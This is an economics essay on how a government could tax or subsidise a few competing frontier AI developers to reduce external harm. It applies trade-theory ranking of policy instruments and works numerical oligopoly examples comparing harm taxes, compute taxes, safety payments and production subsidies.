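# Subsidies and taxes for frontier AI safety when a few firms compete

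## What would a tax or a subsidy for AI safety correct?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a handful of companies develop them. A developer collects the revenue from its models, but other people bear part of the damage the models could do. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer the loss. The standard economic remedy is for a government to charge firms for the harm they cause others, or pay them for the benefits they provide, so that they take those effects into account. For frontier AI, a government could charge for the computation used to train a model or for the harm the model causes, and pay for research that makes models safer.

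A tax or subsidy is simplest to design when many small firms compete and harm to outsiders is the only problem. Neither is true of frontier AI, where a few large developers set their own prices, learn from each other's research and compete to reach the next level of capability first. A tax or subsidy that eases one of the resulting problems can worsen another, so which policies work better depends on the structure of the market and how the firms compete.

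### The market in 2026

Three or four companies train models at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI, which SpaceX owns (Goldstein and Salib, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, 2026). Their ranking changes. Anthropic led in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), but Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure could soon end that lead. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek follow, with models that anyone can download. Goldstein and Salib estimate that those models would have been at the frontier if they had come out six months earlier.

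A model is expensive to develop, but each additional use costs little. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the costs into three parts. Pre-training, which fits a general model to vast amounts of data, costs the same however many people later use the model. Adapting the model to a particular field adds a smaller fixed cost. Only the cost of running the model for customers grows with use. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra pre-training run in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million, and spending on such runs had been roughly tripling each year.

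Anthropic published more recent numbers in October 2026, in its accounts ahead of a stock-market listing. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use.

It is less clear how hard the developers compete on price. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to a textbook price war, because the leading models were near substitutes and many observers believed that prices barely covered the cost of running them. Anthropic's results for early 2025 fit that view, as the company kept only about 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving its customers. A year later it kept about 85 cents, according to Tom's Hardware's figures, or 66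 cents after partner fees and marketing.

Yet customers were paying less for better models. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the small units of text that a model reads) for o3 and then $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Anthropic said that a task on Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cost about 40 per cent less than on Opus 5, and that it had preserved its margins. Falling prices are therefore poor evidence of thin margins, because the developer's own costs may be falling too.

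Scarcity probably held up the 85-cent margin, because customers wanted more computing than Anthropic had. The margin also has to pay for training, and *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the company still made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year. The margin figure also comes from only one company's account of an unusually good half-year.

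Korinek and Vipra see growing pressure towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. As each generation of models costs more to train, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Users' reluctance to switch protects the leading developer, and a developer with better models can use them to write the software for the next ones, which would widen its lead. Large technology companies could also use their control of computing power against independent developers. According to Hindustan Times, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its models and compete with it. Korinek and Vipra add that the market is growing, which works against concentration, and they leave open whether training costs or expected profits will grow faster.

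Goldstein and Salib argue that newcomers can still enter the market and compete. They point out that a fixed cost keeps rivals out only if it is large relative to sales, and that training GPT-5 may have cost around $1 billion when OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. Catching up is even cheaper. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, excluding the research that led up to the final run. V3 was well ahead of GPT-4, on which OpenAI had spent more than $100 million. New firms have also entered repeatedly. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had invented the design behind today's language models, and Korinek and Vipra record that xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

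The DeepSeek example shows that a rival can cheaply reach last year's frontier, but it is of limited use to a government worried about safety, because new dangers are likely to appear first at this year's frontier. Spending there has outgrown Goldstein and Salib's comparison. Anthropic alone has signed computing contracts worth roughly $800 billion, by Tom's Hardware's count, although these cover serving customers as well as training, and some are conditional. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, finds meaningful concentration among model developers and significant uncertainty about what comes next. It is safest to assume that the market consists of a few firms that can now charge well above their running costs but may lose that ability.

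### Four market failures

External harm is harm that falls on people other than the firm that causes it. For example, a model might help an amateur attack a power grid while its developer pays nothing towards the repairs. Developers acknowledge the danger and take some precautions. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In April 2026 it withheld its Mythos model from the public after the model had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws. But CNAS stresses that such safeguards are discretionary. Reputation, the law and cautious business customers make a developer take some of the external harm into account, and a tax or subsidy has to correct for the rest.

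Knowledge about safety also spills over to rivals. A developer might spend $50 million on a test that detects when a model is deceiving its users, then publish it, and three competitors could adopt it for free. Because the developer weighs the cost only against its own benefit, it does too little of this research. It would still do too little if it had to pay for all the harm its own models caused. The size of the spillover is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapur judge in *Up the Stack* that know-how about building models spreads fast between developers, but Korinek and Vipra report that developers have published their research less freely since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Secrecy reduces the spillover, but it also means that each developer has to repeat the others' work.

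Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above cost. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a task that costs it $2 to run. A small clinic that values the task at $5 won't buy it, so society loses the $3 difference between the clinic's benefit and the developer's cost.

The fourth failure is overspending to be first. If two developers each spend an extra $1 billion to release a month before the other and end up releasing on the same day, neither gains the lead it paid for, though users may gain something from the earlier date. Haste can also increase external harm. Korinek and Vipra warn that competition may lead developers to cut corners on safety research, and one developer acting alone has little reason to hold back. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the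 rest of the industry does.

These failures distort the market in different directions. External harm and racing lead to too much frontier development, too soon, while market power leads to too little use of existing models. Spillovers lead to too little safety knowledge.

### Four instruments

| Instrument | What the government does | Which decision of the firm it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research subsidy | Pays for research or measures that make models less likely to cause harm | How much to spend on safety |
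| Production subsidy | Lowers the cost of building or supplying models, whether or not they are safe | How much to build and supply |
| Training-compute tax | Charges for the computation used to train a model | How large a training run to make |
| Harm tax | Charges the firm some share of the external harm it causes | Every choice that affects harm, including training, testing and release |

A little notation makes the differences exact. Let a developer sell *q* units of use at price *p*, each of which costs *c* to run. It trains its model with *x* units of computation at a cost of *k* each and spends *s* on safety. Without any intervention,

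profit = (*p* − *c*)*q* − *kx* − *s*.

External harm, *H*, is missing from this line, and so the developer neglects it. With all four instruments in place the line becomes

profit = (*p* − *c* + *b*)*q* − (*k* + *t*)*x* − (1 − *σ*)*s* − *τH*,

where *b* is a production subsidy per unit sold, *t* is the training-compute tax, *σ* is the share of safety spending that the government pays, and *τ* is the share of external harm that the developer must pay for.

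Only the last term contains the harm itself. If *τ* equals 1, the developer treats a dollar of damage to strangers as a dollar of its own costs, and it can choose the cheapest way to avoid that damage, whether that is a smaller model, longer tests or a narrower release. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. It works only if somebody can measure *H* and the firm can pay.

The training-compute tax requires much less information, but it charges a careful developer and a careless one the same amount for training runs of the same size. A production subsidy can also take the form of cheap computing. If developers use that computing for training, the subsidy is a negative training-compute tax. Public money for safety research can go to a university instead of a developer, in which case it affects developers only through results they can use.

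The targeting principle in trade economics is to choose the instrument that acts most directly on the failure being corrected. Applying it requires judging all the instruments by the same measure of success.

### What counts as welfare

Welfare means consumer benefit plus profits, minus external harm and the cost of public funds. Consumer benefit is what a service is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. A higher price moves money from users to the developer, so it changes welfare only if it drives users away. External harm is counted as an expected value, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in damage counts as $1 billion.

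The cost of public funds is what society gives up when the government raises money, including the work and investment that taxes discourage. Suppose, for illustration, that raising $1 costs society $1.30 and that the government gives a developer $100 million for safety research. If the developer does $100 million of research that it would not otherwise have done, welfare rises only if expected harm falls by more than $130 million, counting any benefits to rivals' safety. If the developer would have done the same research anyway, its profits rise by $100 million, taxpayers lose $130 million, and society is $30 million worse off. A tax has the opposite effect, because its revenue lets the government reduce other taxes.

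The measure does not account for who gains and who loses. It also leaves out political power, which Korinek and Vipra consider a separate reason to worry about concentration in AI.

### Three ways to compete

In quantity (Cournot) competition, each firm chooses how much to supply, given what the others supply, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. If the price in dollars equals 100 minus the number of units on the market, and each unit costs $20 to supply, three identical firms will each supply 20 units at a price of $40. None would gain by adding a unit, because the extra supply would lower the price of its other units. Leaving external harm aside, 80 units would be best for society, but the market provides 60. With nine firms, it would provide 72 at a price of $28. This model suits an industry that must build capacity in advance, and Anthropic buys its computing 12 to 18 months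 ahead.

In price competition, or Bertrand competition, each firm chooses its price, given the others' prices. If the products are identical, buyers can switch freely and every firm has capacity to spare, a firm can take all the customers by charging slightly less than its rivals. Two firms are then enough to bring the price in the same example down to $20. Narayanan and Kapur think frontier models come unusually close to these conditions. At least three developers offer similar models at similar cost, and software can route a customer's requests to any of them. Narayanan and Kapur expect prices to approach running costs once the shortage of computing ends. Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives ahead of revenue. But a price equal to running cost leaves nothing to pay for training, so developers have a strong reason to avoid competing on price alone. Narayanan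 and Kapur expect them to do so by selling products that store a customer's records and run its daily work, which are much harder to switch away from than a model alone.

In a race, most of the reward goes to the firm that first reaches a goal. Suppose two developers compete for a $10 billion prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. Each will spend $2.5 billion. If both spent half as much, their chances would stay the same and each would save $1.25 billion, but either could then gain by spending more. AI resembles such a race more closely the longer a lead lasts. If followers catch up within six months, as Goldstein and Salib expect, coming first earns little more than half a year of higher prices. If better models speed up work on their successors, a firm with a small lead could extend it until it takes the whole market. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's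 prospectus as a plan for this second case, in which AI improves itself and a company without such AI loses to its rivals. Narayanan and Kapur consider such a leap highly implausible.

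## How does trade theory rank policy instruments?

Economists worked out how to rank taxes and subsidies in the 1960s, during a debate about tariffs, which are taxes on imports. Concern about poor countries' development had revived interest in protection after the war, as Johnson noted in *Optimal Trade Intervention in the Presence of Domestic Distortions* (1965). Suppose a young industry teaches skills that benefit the rest of the economy, but nobody pays it for doing so. It will produce too little, and a tariff would help it by making imports more expensive. Jagdish Bhagwati and V. K. Ramaswami accepted in 1963 that such an industry might deserve help, but showed that a tariff was a poor way to give it. According to Panagariya's *Bhagwati and Ramaswami* (2006), their article went against the prevailing view by establishing the case for free trade in a small country that cannot influence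 world prices, even where its domestic markets fail.

### A subsidy against a tariff

A hypothetical small country can import batteries at a world price of $100. At that price, its own firms make 10,000 a year and its consumers buy 20,000, so it imports 10,000. Home firms make 100 more batteries a year for each extra dollar they receive per battery, and consumers buy 100 fewer for each extra dollar they pay. Each battery made at home also gives neighbouring firms know-how worth $40, for which the maker earns nothing.

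Home firms make batteries until the cost of making one more reaches $100. The country would gain if they continued until that cost reached $140, because each battery also creates $40 of know-how. A production subsidy of $40 per battery does this. Firms receive $140 per battery and make 14,000, while consumers still pay $100 and buy 20,000. The 4,000 extra batteries cost on average $20 more than imports, but each creates $40 of know-how, so the country gains 4,000 × $20 = $80,000.

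A tariff of $40 also raises home production to 14,000, because firms can now charge $140. But consumers also pay $140, so they buy only 16,000. The 4,000 batteries they give up were worth $120 to them on average, and the country could have imported them for $100. The country therefore loses 4,000 × $20 = $80,000, which cancels the whole gain.

The subsidy corrects the problem with producers' decisions by creating a wedge, or gap, between the world price and the price producers face at home. The tariff creates the same wedge for producers but adds a second one for consumers, whose decisions needed no correction. A $40 tariff is equivalent to a $40 production subsidy combined with a $40 tax on consumption.

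A smaller tariff of $20 does better. The country gains $60,000 from extra production and loses $20,000 from lower consumption. The net gain of $40,000 is the most any tariff can achieve here, and it is half of what the subsidy achieves. A consumption tax alone would reduce battery purchases without increasing home production.

Bhagwati (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Commercial Policy*, compared two subsidies using the example of apples and honey. Bees feed on the blossom of a nearby orchard, but the beekeeper pays the grower nothing, so growers produce too few apples. A subsidy for growing apples solves the problem. A subsidy for exporting them can increase production by the same amount, but it also raises the price at home, so people there eat too few.

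### The targeting principle

In *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare* (1969, final version 1971), Bhagwati extended the ranking to four kinds of failure, drawing on results he had derived with Ramaswami and T. N. Srinivasan.

| What is wrong | Best instrument | Next best | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country can move world prices, but its traders ignore this | Tariff | Tax or subsidy on production, consumption, or the use of labour or capital | |
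| Production at home benefits other firms | Production subsidy | Tariff, or subsidy for using labour or capital | Tax or subsidy on consumption |
| Sellers charge all buyers a uniform premium over cost | Consumption subsidy | Tax or subsidy on trade | Tax or subsidy on production, labour or capital |
| One industry has to pay more than another for the same labour | Wage subsidy | Production subsidy, then tariff | Tax or subsidy on consumption |

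The last row shows that an instrument works less well the further it acts from the source of the distortion. If a factory has to pay more than a farm for the same worker, it hires too few people and uses too much machinery. A wage subsidy corrects both problems. With a production subsidy, the factory grows and hires more people, but it still uses too much machinery per worker. A tariff has the same defect and also raises the price consumers pay.

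In every row, the best instrument is a tax or subsidy aimed directly at the source of the failure, as the targeting principle requires. Econlib's *Jagdish Bhagwati* traces the principle to the 1963 article, and Johnson put forward essentially the same rule two years later. A tariff can be the direct instrument, as in the first row, where the failure lies in trade itself.

A similar rule applies when a government has a fixed political goal. Bhagwati shows that if it wants a certain level of home production for defence, a production subsidy achieves this with the smallest loss of welfare. If it wants fewer imports for their own sake, a tariff does. The government therefore has to decide what it wants to change before it can rank the instruments.

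Costinot and Werning (2026), in *Should We Tax Trade?*, give the principle a modern form. They liken a tariff to "acupuncture with a fork" and recommend needles instead. Their formula for the best tariff, when home producers or consumers impose a cost on others, is

best tariff = (*h* − *d*) × Δ*e*/Δ*m*,

where *h* is the harm to others from one more unit of the activity *e*, *d* is any tax that the government already charges on that activity, and Δ*e*/Δ*m* is the change in the activity for each extra unit imported.

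In the battery example, *e* is home production. Each battery made at home benefits others by $40, so its harm is −$40. Raising the tariff by a dollar adds 100 batteries to home production and takes 100 from consumption, so imports fall by 200 and Δ*e*/Δ*m* is −½. With no subsidy, the best tariff is −$40 × −½ = $20, as before. Once the government pays firms the full $40, *d* is also −$40, so the bracket and the best tariff are both zero. The formula therefore gives the size of an indirect tax when a direct one is missing or too small, and shows why none is needed when the direct one is right.

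### When the ranking fails

Costinot and Werning identify two situations in which a government may lack an instrument that acts directly on the problem it wants to correct. First, a country can tax its own carbon emissions but not those of foreign firms, so its most direct option is to tax imports according to their effect on foreign emissions. Second, domestic instruments can be too coarse. If imports lower some workers' wages and the government can compensate them only through the income tax, a tariff may usefully supplement that tax. But using estimates of how Chinese imports affected American wages, Costinot and Werning calculate that the best tariff for this purpose would be 0.07 per cent, so a valid argument for an indirect instrument may justify using it very little.

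The ranking also assumes that governments can raise money cheaply. The battery subsidy goes to all 14,000 batteries and costs the government $560,000. At the earlier illustrative cost of $1.30 for each dollar raised, the extra cost is $168,000, more than twice the gain from the subsidy. A subsidy of about $6 per battery would still produce a gain, but only about $3,000. The $20 tariff is now much better, because it brings in $120,000 that lets the government cut other taxes, raising the total gain from $40,000 to $76,000. Even if the government could limit the subsidy to the 4,000 extra batteries, the gain would be $32,000, less than half the gain from the tariff. Bhagwati conceded in a footnote that governments cannot in practice raise revenue through lump-sum taxes, which take a fixed amount from each person and so don't discourage any activity.

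Finally, no other failure should remain uncorrected. This matters because an economy works perfectly only if it meets a set of conditions, such as every price being equal to the cost of supplying one more unit. In their 1956 theorem of the second best, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one of these conditions cannot hold, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable.

Lancaster illustrated the theorem with three industries, as Gradoz (2025) recounts in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*. The first is competitive, the second is a monopoly that the government cannot change, and the third is a monopoly whose price the government regulates. Normally it would be best to set the regulated price equal to the cost of producing one more unit, but with the other monopoly in place, the price should generally be higher.

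Suppose that a railway charges $10 for a journey that costs it $6, and that a bus journey also costs $6. If the bus fare is $6, a passenger who values the train $2 more than the bus will still take the bus to save $4. The two journeys use the same resources, so society loses $2. A higher bus fare would send some of these passengers back to the train, although other people would stop travelling. The best bus fare therefore lies between $6 and $10.

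The battery tariff has the same problem. If the country starts with a $40 tariff and no subsidy, cutting the tariff to $20 gains $40,000. Cutting it further to zero loses that $40,000, because nothing else encourages firms to produce the know-how. Bhagwati proved that, in general, reducing one distortion need not raise welfare while another remains.

He also found that if the country has a consumption tax instead of a tariff, reducing that tax always helps, even though home production is still too low, because the tax affects only what consumers buy. Second-best problems arise when correcting one failure also changes a decision that another failure has already distorted.

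*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, a reply to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, argues in its abstract that second-best theory creates no general presumption for any policy, including the status quo. The theory therefore gives governments no general reason to leave imperfect markets alone. Governments have to find out which market failures are large and which decisions each instrument would change.

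### A ranking for frontier AI

Frontier AI has several market failures, and the targeting principle implies a different policy instrument for each. The following ranking is a hypothesis that holds only to the extent that AI meets the conditions assumed in trade theory.

| What is wrong | Most direct instrument | Indirect instruments | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers ignore external harm | Harm tax | Safety research subsidy, training-compute tax | Production subsidy |
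| Developers do too little safety research because rivals share the benefit | Safety research subsidy | Harm tax | Production subsidy |
| Market power keeps the use of existing models too low | Production subsidy | | Harm tax, training-compute tax |

To start with external harm, suppose a developer could spend $20 million on tests that would prevent $60 million of expected harm. A tax on the full expected harm would fall by $60 million if the developer ran the tests, so it would run them. A tax on training compute gives it no such incentive, and also falls on large training runs that endanger nobody, much as the battery tariff falls on consumers.

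Costinot and Werning's formula carries over to this case. In the notation of the developer's profit line, where *H* is external harm, *x* is training computation and *τ* is the share of harm that the developer already pays for, the best training-compute tax is

*t* = (1 − *τ*) × Δ*H*/Δ*x*.

If an extra unit of computation adds $200 of expected harm and developers pay for a quarter of that harm, the tax should be $150 per unit. If they pay for all of it, the tax should be zero. The added harm per unit, Δ*H*/Δ*x*, is difficult to estimate because it has to include everything developers do in response to the tax. If they train smaller models but also test them less, harm falls by less than it would from the change in size alone, and the right tax is lower.

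Lawmakers can make an indirect instrument more precise. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that firms can restructure to avoid rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation. It suggests exemptions based on benchmarks, so that a tax falls more heavily on systems that fail a public standard. Such a tax would at least give firms a reason to test their systems. The paper also objects to taxing some harms, however well targeted the tax, because charging for a violation of people's rights may imply that the violation is acceptable once somebody has paid.

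Safety research needs its own subsidy even if a full harm tax is in place. Suppose the $50 million deception test from the earlier example would prevent $20 million of expected harm from each of the four developers' models. Society would gain a net $30 million, but a developer that paid for the test would save only $20 million in harm tax, so it wouldn't build the test unless the government contributed at least $30 million. If there were no harm tax and the developer had no other reason to care about the harm, the government would have to pay the full $50 million. The two instruments work better together because the tax makes developers account for harm from their own models, while the subsidy rewards them for research that also prevents harm from other developers' models.

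A production subsidy ranks last for safety because it supports safe and unsafe models alike, but it ranks first against undersupply because a lower price would bring in users such as the clinic that could not justify paying $10 a task. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds in a theoretical model that compute subsidies can make consumers better off, although under some conditions they reduce the profits of the firms that adapt models for customers.

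This scheme fits overspending to be first less well, since none of the four instruments targets haste directly. The training-compute tax comes closest because computation is a large part of what competing developers overspend on.

The conditions behind the ranking look doubtful for frontier AI. Nobody can yet measure expected harm well, and a developer could not pay for a catastrophe larger than its own assets. A harm tax on a firm with market power may reduce supply that is already too low. Developers abroad may be out of a government's reach. Trade economists, including Brander and Spencer and later Eaton and Grossman, have also shown that governments may subsidise or tax their own firms to win profits from foreign rivals. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who race to build a new system and each decide how much to spend on safety. Although compute subsidies rank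 last for safety, in this model a large enough one to a single developer can make the outcome as safe as the government likes.

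## Does the ranking hold when the firms have market power?

A harm tax is the best remedy for external harm when firms would otherwise supply the right amount. Firms with market power supply too little, and a tax makes them supply even less. James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that taxing a monopolist for the full harm it causes can therefore leave society worse off. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a task that costs it $2 to run and does $3 of harm to outsiders. A customer who would pay $9 doesn't buy, although serving her would cost society only $5. A $3 tax would raise the price and turn away more customers like her.

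*The Pigouvian tax rule under monopoly* (Barnett, 1980) shows that the tax on a monopolist should be lower than the harm the firm causes, by an amount that grows with the gap between its price and its cost. The tax can be closer to the full harm if the firm can reduce the harm without selling much less.

### The best output tax for a few firms

The numbers in this example are invented. Several identical firms compete by choosing how many AI tasks to sell. When they sell *Q* million tasks in total, the price is 10 − *Q* dollars above the running cost. Each task causes *d* dollars of external harm, and the government charges the firms *t* dollars per task. This output tax stands in for a training-compute tax, since a firm pays the same amount however safe its model is.

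If one firm sells *q* million tasks and its rivals sell *R* million, its profit in millions of dollars is

(10 − *R* − *q* − *t*)*q*.

Selling one more task adds 10 − *R* − 2*q* − *t* to profit, because the extra supply also lowers the price of the firm's other tasks. The firm stops expanding sales when this added profit falls to zero. With *n* identical firms, *R* equals (*n* − 1)*q*, so each firm sells (10 − *t*)/(*n* + 1) and together they sell *n*(10 − *t*)/(*n* + 1).

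Society gains from another task as long as the buyer values it at more than the running cost plus the harm. The best total is therefore 10 − *d*. The firms will choose that total if

*t* = *d* − (10 − *d*)/*n*.

The last term is the markup that the firms themselves add at the best output. This markup already discourages some use, so the tax only has to make up the difference between the markup and the harm. The results below are for harm of $4 per task, with welfare in millions of dollars.

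| Number of firms | Markup with no tax | Best tax per task | Welfare with no tax | Welfare with a $4 tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | −$2.00 (a subsidy) | 17.50 | 13.50 |
| 2 | $3.33 | $1.00 | 17.78 | 16.00 |
| 3 | $2.50 | $2.00 | 16.88 | 16.88 |
| 4 | $2.00 | $2.50 | 16.00 | 17.28 |
| 10 | $0.91 | $3.40 | 13.22 | 17.85 |

The best tax gives welfare of 18.00 in every row. With one or two firms, taxing the full harm is worse than doing nothing. With three it makes no difference, and with four or more it helps. Three or four companies train models at the frontier, so the actual number could easily fall on either side of the break-even point. That point would fall as the harm rose, from eight firms at $2 of harm per task to two firms at $5.

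A simpler test is to compare the markup with the harm. If the markup is larger, the next task is worth more than it costs society, so a small subsidy would help. If it is smaller, a small tax would help. According to the abstract of *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets*, Asch and Seneca found that the gain or loss from a full tax on a monopoly depends on the same comparison.

At Anthropic's 85-cent margin, a $10 task carries a markup of $8.50. If market power explained all of that markup, a tax on use would help only if the task did more than $8.50 of harm. But a shortage of computing probably explains part of it. When capacity is full, serving one customer means turning another away, so the true cost of a task is higher than the running cost. A subsidy would then raise the developer's profit without increasing the number of tasks completed.

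How firms compete matters as much as how many there are. If two firms with identical products compete on price, they push it down to the running cost. In the example, they would sell 10 million tasks and welfare would be 10.00. The full $4 tax would then raise welfare by 8.00, to 18.00, whereas it lowers welfare by 1.78 when the same two firms compete on quantity.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) places several layers of the AI industry, including chips, cloud computing and access to frontier models, much closer to concentrated oligopoly than to perfect competition. It also finds that most of the effect of competition comes from the first few rivals. Likewise, in the tax formula, going from one firm to three raises the best tax by $4, while going from ten to twenty-five raises it by 36 cents.

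*Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition* (Requate, 2005) surveys research on polluting firms with market power, from monopoly through quantity and price competition to markets with free entry. It focuses on emission taxes, tradable permits and standards. Some of the later results conflict with Barnett's. If firms have different costs, the best tax can exceed the harm, because it can shift production from higher-cost firms to lower-cost ones.

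### When firms can make their models safer

An output tax reduces harm only by reducing use. Plott objected in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* that economists since Pigou had placed the tax on a factory's product rather than on the smoke that did the damage. He considered this fundamentally incorrect except under restrictive conditions. For AI, the objection means a government should reward developers for making each task safer.

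To include this, suppose two firms can each cut the harm per task from $4 to 4 − *s* dollars by spending *s*² million dollars. Cutting it by $1 costs $1 million, and cutting it by $2 costs $4 million. The cost does not depend on how many tasks the firm sells, like the cost of a test that a developer runs once for each model.

The example rests on several assumptions:

- Output stands in for compute, so a firm that sells more also trains more.
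- Safety work has no spillovers. Each firm's spending protects only the people whom its own model could harm.
- The firms do not race, and neither gains from finishing early.
- Firms get no private reward for safety, so without a policy they spend nothing on it.
- The two firms are identical, stay in the market, and choose output and safety at the same time.
- The government can measure both harm and safety.

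Under a full harm tax, a firm selling *q* million tasks saves *q* million dollars in tax for each dollar it cuts from the harm per task. A further small cut costs 2*s* million dollars per dollar cut, so the firm chooses *s* = *q*/2. Its best output satisfies 6 + *s* = 3*q*, so *q* = 2.4 and *s* = 1.2.

The government could instead pay for verified safety. If it pays each firm 10/3 million dollars for every dollar the firm cuts from the harm per task, the firm chooses *s* = 5/3. This is the right rate because each firm sells 10/3 million tasks, so cutting the harm per task by one dollar prevents 10/3 million dollars of harm.

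The table compares six policies. Output is in millions of tasks, and total harm and welfare are in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Output | Harm per task | Total harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 6.67 | $4.00 | 26.67 | 17.78 |
| Output tax of $1 | 6.00 | $4.00 | 24.00 | 18.00 |
| Production subsidy of $2 | 8.00 | $4.00 | 32.00 | 16.00 |
| Full harm tax | 4.80 | $2.80 | 13.44 | 20.16 |
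| Safety payment of 10/3 | 6.67 | $2.33 | 15.56 | 23.33 |
| Safety payment of 4 and production subsidy of $2 | 8.00 | $2.00 | 16.00 | 24.00 |

The harm tax does much better than the output tax because it makes the models safer. It also results in the lowest total harm. Yet the safety payment gives higher welfare, because it leaves output unchanged, while the harm tax cuts output by more than a quarter. Lower output also gives the firms less reason to invest in safety, since a safer model then prevents harm on fewer tasks.

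Charging less than the full harm raises welfare slightly. The best rate is about 60 per cent of the harm, which gives welfare of 20.86. The best output tax was only a quarter of the harm, so the example fits Barnett's point that a tax can be closer to the full harm when firms can reduce the harm in ways other than cutting output.

If the government covered half the cost of safety work and did nothing else, these firms would do none, because they would still pay the other half and gain nothing. The payment works because it is based on the result rather than the cost. Each firm receives $5.56 million for work that costs it $2.78 million, so half of the payment is profit.

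### From an output tax to a production subsidy

With no safety work, the best policy on output is a tax of $1 per task. Once the government pays enough for safety, the best policy becomes a subsidy of $2 per task. With no policy, the price is $3.33 above the running cost and each task does $4 of harm, so the last task sold is worth less to its buyer than it costs society. The safety payment cuts the harm to $2.33 and leaves the price unchanged. The last task is then worth $1 more than it costs society, so the firms are selling too few tasks.

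For two firms, the best output tax is 1 − 1.5*s* dollars per task. The tax falls to zero when *s* reaches two-thirds, which lowers the harm to the $3.33 markup. At *s* = 2 the tax is −$2, which is the subsidy in the last row of the table. The safety payment rises to 4 in that row because each firm now sells 4 million tasks, so each cut in harm prevents more damage.

A production subsidy thus lowers welfare by 1.78 when the government uses it alone, but adds 0.67 when it accompanies a payment for safety. A government considering subsidized computing for AI developers would need to know how safe their models are to tell whether the subsidy would help.

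A full harm tax also reaches 24.00 if the government adds a production subsidy of $4 per task. The tax makes firms account for harm, and the subsidy offsets their market power. This follows the targeting principle of using a separate instrument for each failure. The harm tax alone falls short because a single instrument then has to correct both failures.

The safety payment outperforms the harm tax only when there are few firms. If the government sets the payment to match each firm's output, welfare with four firms is 20.00 under the payment and 19.56 under the harm tax. With five firms, welfare is higher under the harm tax, at 19.34 compared with 18.75. More competition increases use, and the harm tax then raises welfare by restraining it.

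The 24.00 figure is the best possible result only if two firms share the market equally and each pays for its own safety work. If they could share one safety programme, $16 million would remove the harm from every task. The firms could then sell 10 million tasks at the running cost, and welfare would be 34.00. In this example, duplicated safety work therefore lowers welfare more than either market power or the wrong tax does.

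### When public money is costly

The comparison so far counts a dollar paid by the government the same as a dollar received. If raising a dollar costs $1.30, as in the earlier illustration, each dollar of subsidy costs an extra 30 cents and each dollar of tax revenue saves 30 cents. The next table adds this effect, in millions of dollars, while keeping each policy's rates fixed.

| Policy | Government's balance | Welfare before the cost of public funds | Welfare after it |
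|---|---|---|---|
| Full harm tax | +13.44 | 20.16 | 24.19 |
| Safety payment of 10/3 | −11.11 | 23.33 | 20.00 |
| Output tax of $1 | +6.00 | 18.00 | 19.80 |
| No policy | 0 | 17.78 | 17.78 |
| Safety payment of 4 and production subsidy of $2 | −32.00 | 24.00 | 14.40 |
| Production subsidy of $2 | −16.00 | 16.00 | 11.20 |

The harm tax now ranks first, and the combined package falls from first to second-last. The package costs taxpayers $32 million and mostly benefits the firms, whose profits rise from $11.11 million to $20 million each.

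The ranking changes even if public money costs much less than this. Among these six policies, the combined package is best only if the extra cost of public money is below about 3 cents per dollar. The safety payment is best between about 3 and 13 cents, and the harm tax is best above that.

Buchanan's objection to a full tax also weakens. The $4 output tax gave welfare of 16.00, less than no policy, but it raises $16 million. With the extra 30 cents per dollar of revenue, welfare rises to 20.80, above both no policy and the $1 tax.

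Keeping the rates fixed understates how well some policies can do, because a government that found money costly would choose different rates. The best output tax would then be $2.89 and give welfare of 21.32. The best safety payment would be 2.08 and give 21.25. A government that could combine a safety payment with an output tax or subsidy would pay 1.61 for safety and tax output at $2.26 per task, which gives 23.23. The production subsidy becomes a tax again because the revenue is now worth more than the extra use. A harm tax still gives the highest welfare, 24.31, at its best rate of about 85 per cent of the harm.

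The government could pay for safety and increase use more cheaply. If it could reimburse only what the firms spend on safety, the safety payment in the table would score 21.67 instead of 20.00. A price limit could replace the production subsidy. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), a study of AI and inequality, finds that a monopolist restricts the supply of AI, and that fixing the price at the competitive level removes the problem. In the example, capping the price at $2 above the running cost and paying 4 for safety would produce the same output and safety as the combined package for half the public money. This policy would score 19.20.

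A cap would also leave the firms less profit to pay for training. The example omits training costs, which do not affect the ranking as long as both firms can cover them. But under the full harm tax, each firm earns $4.32 million. If training cost each firm $5 million, at least one would leave the market, and the example's figures would no longer apply.

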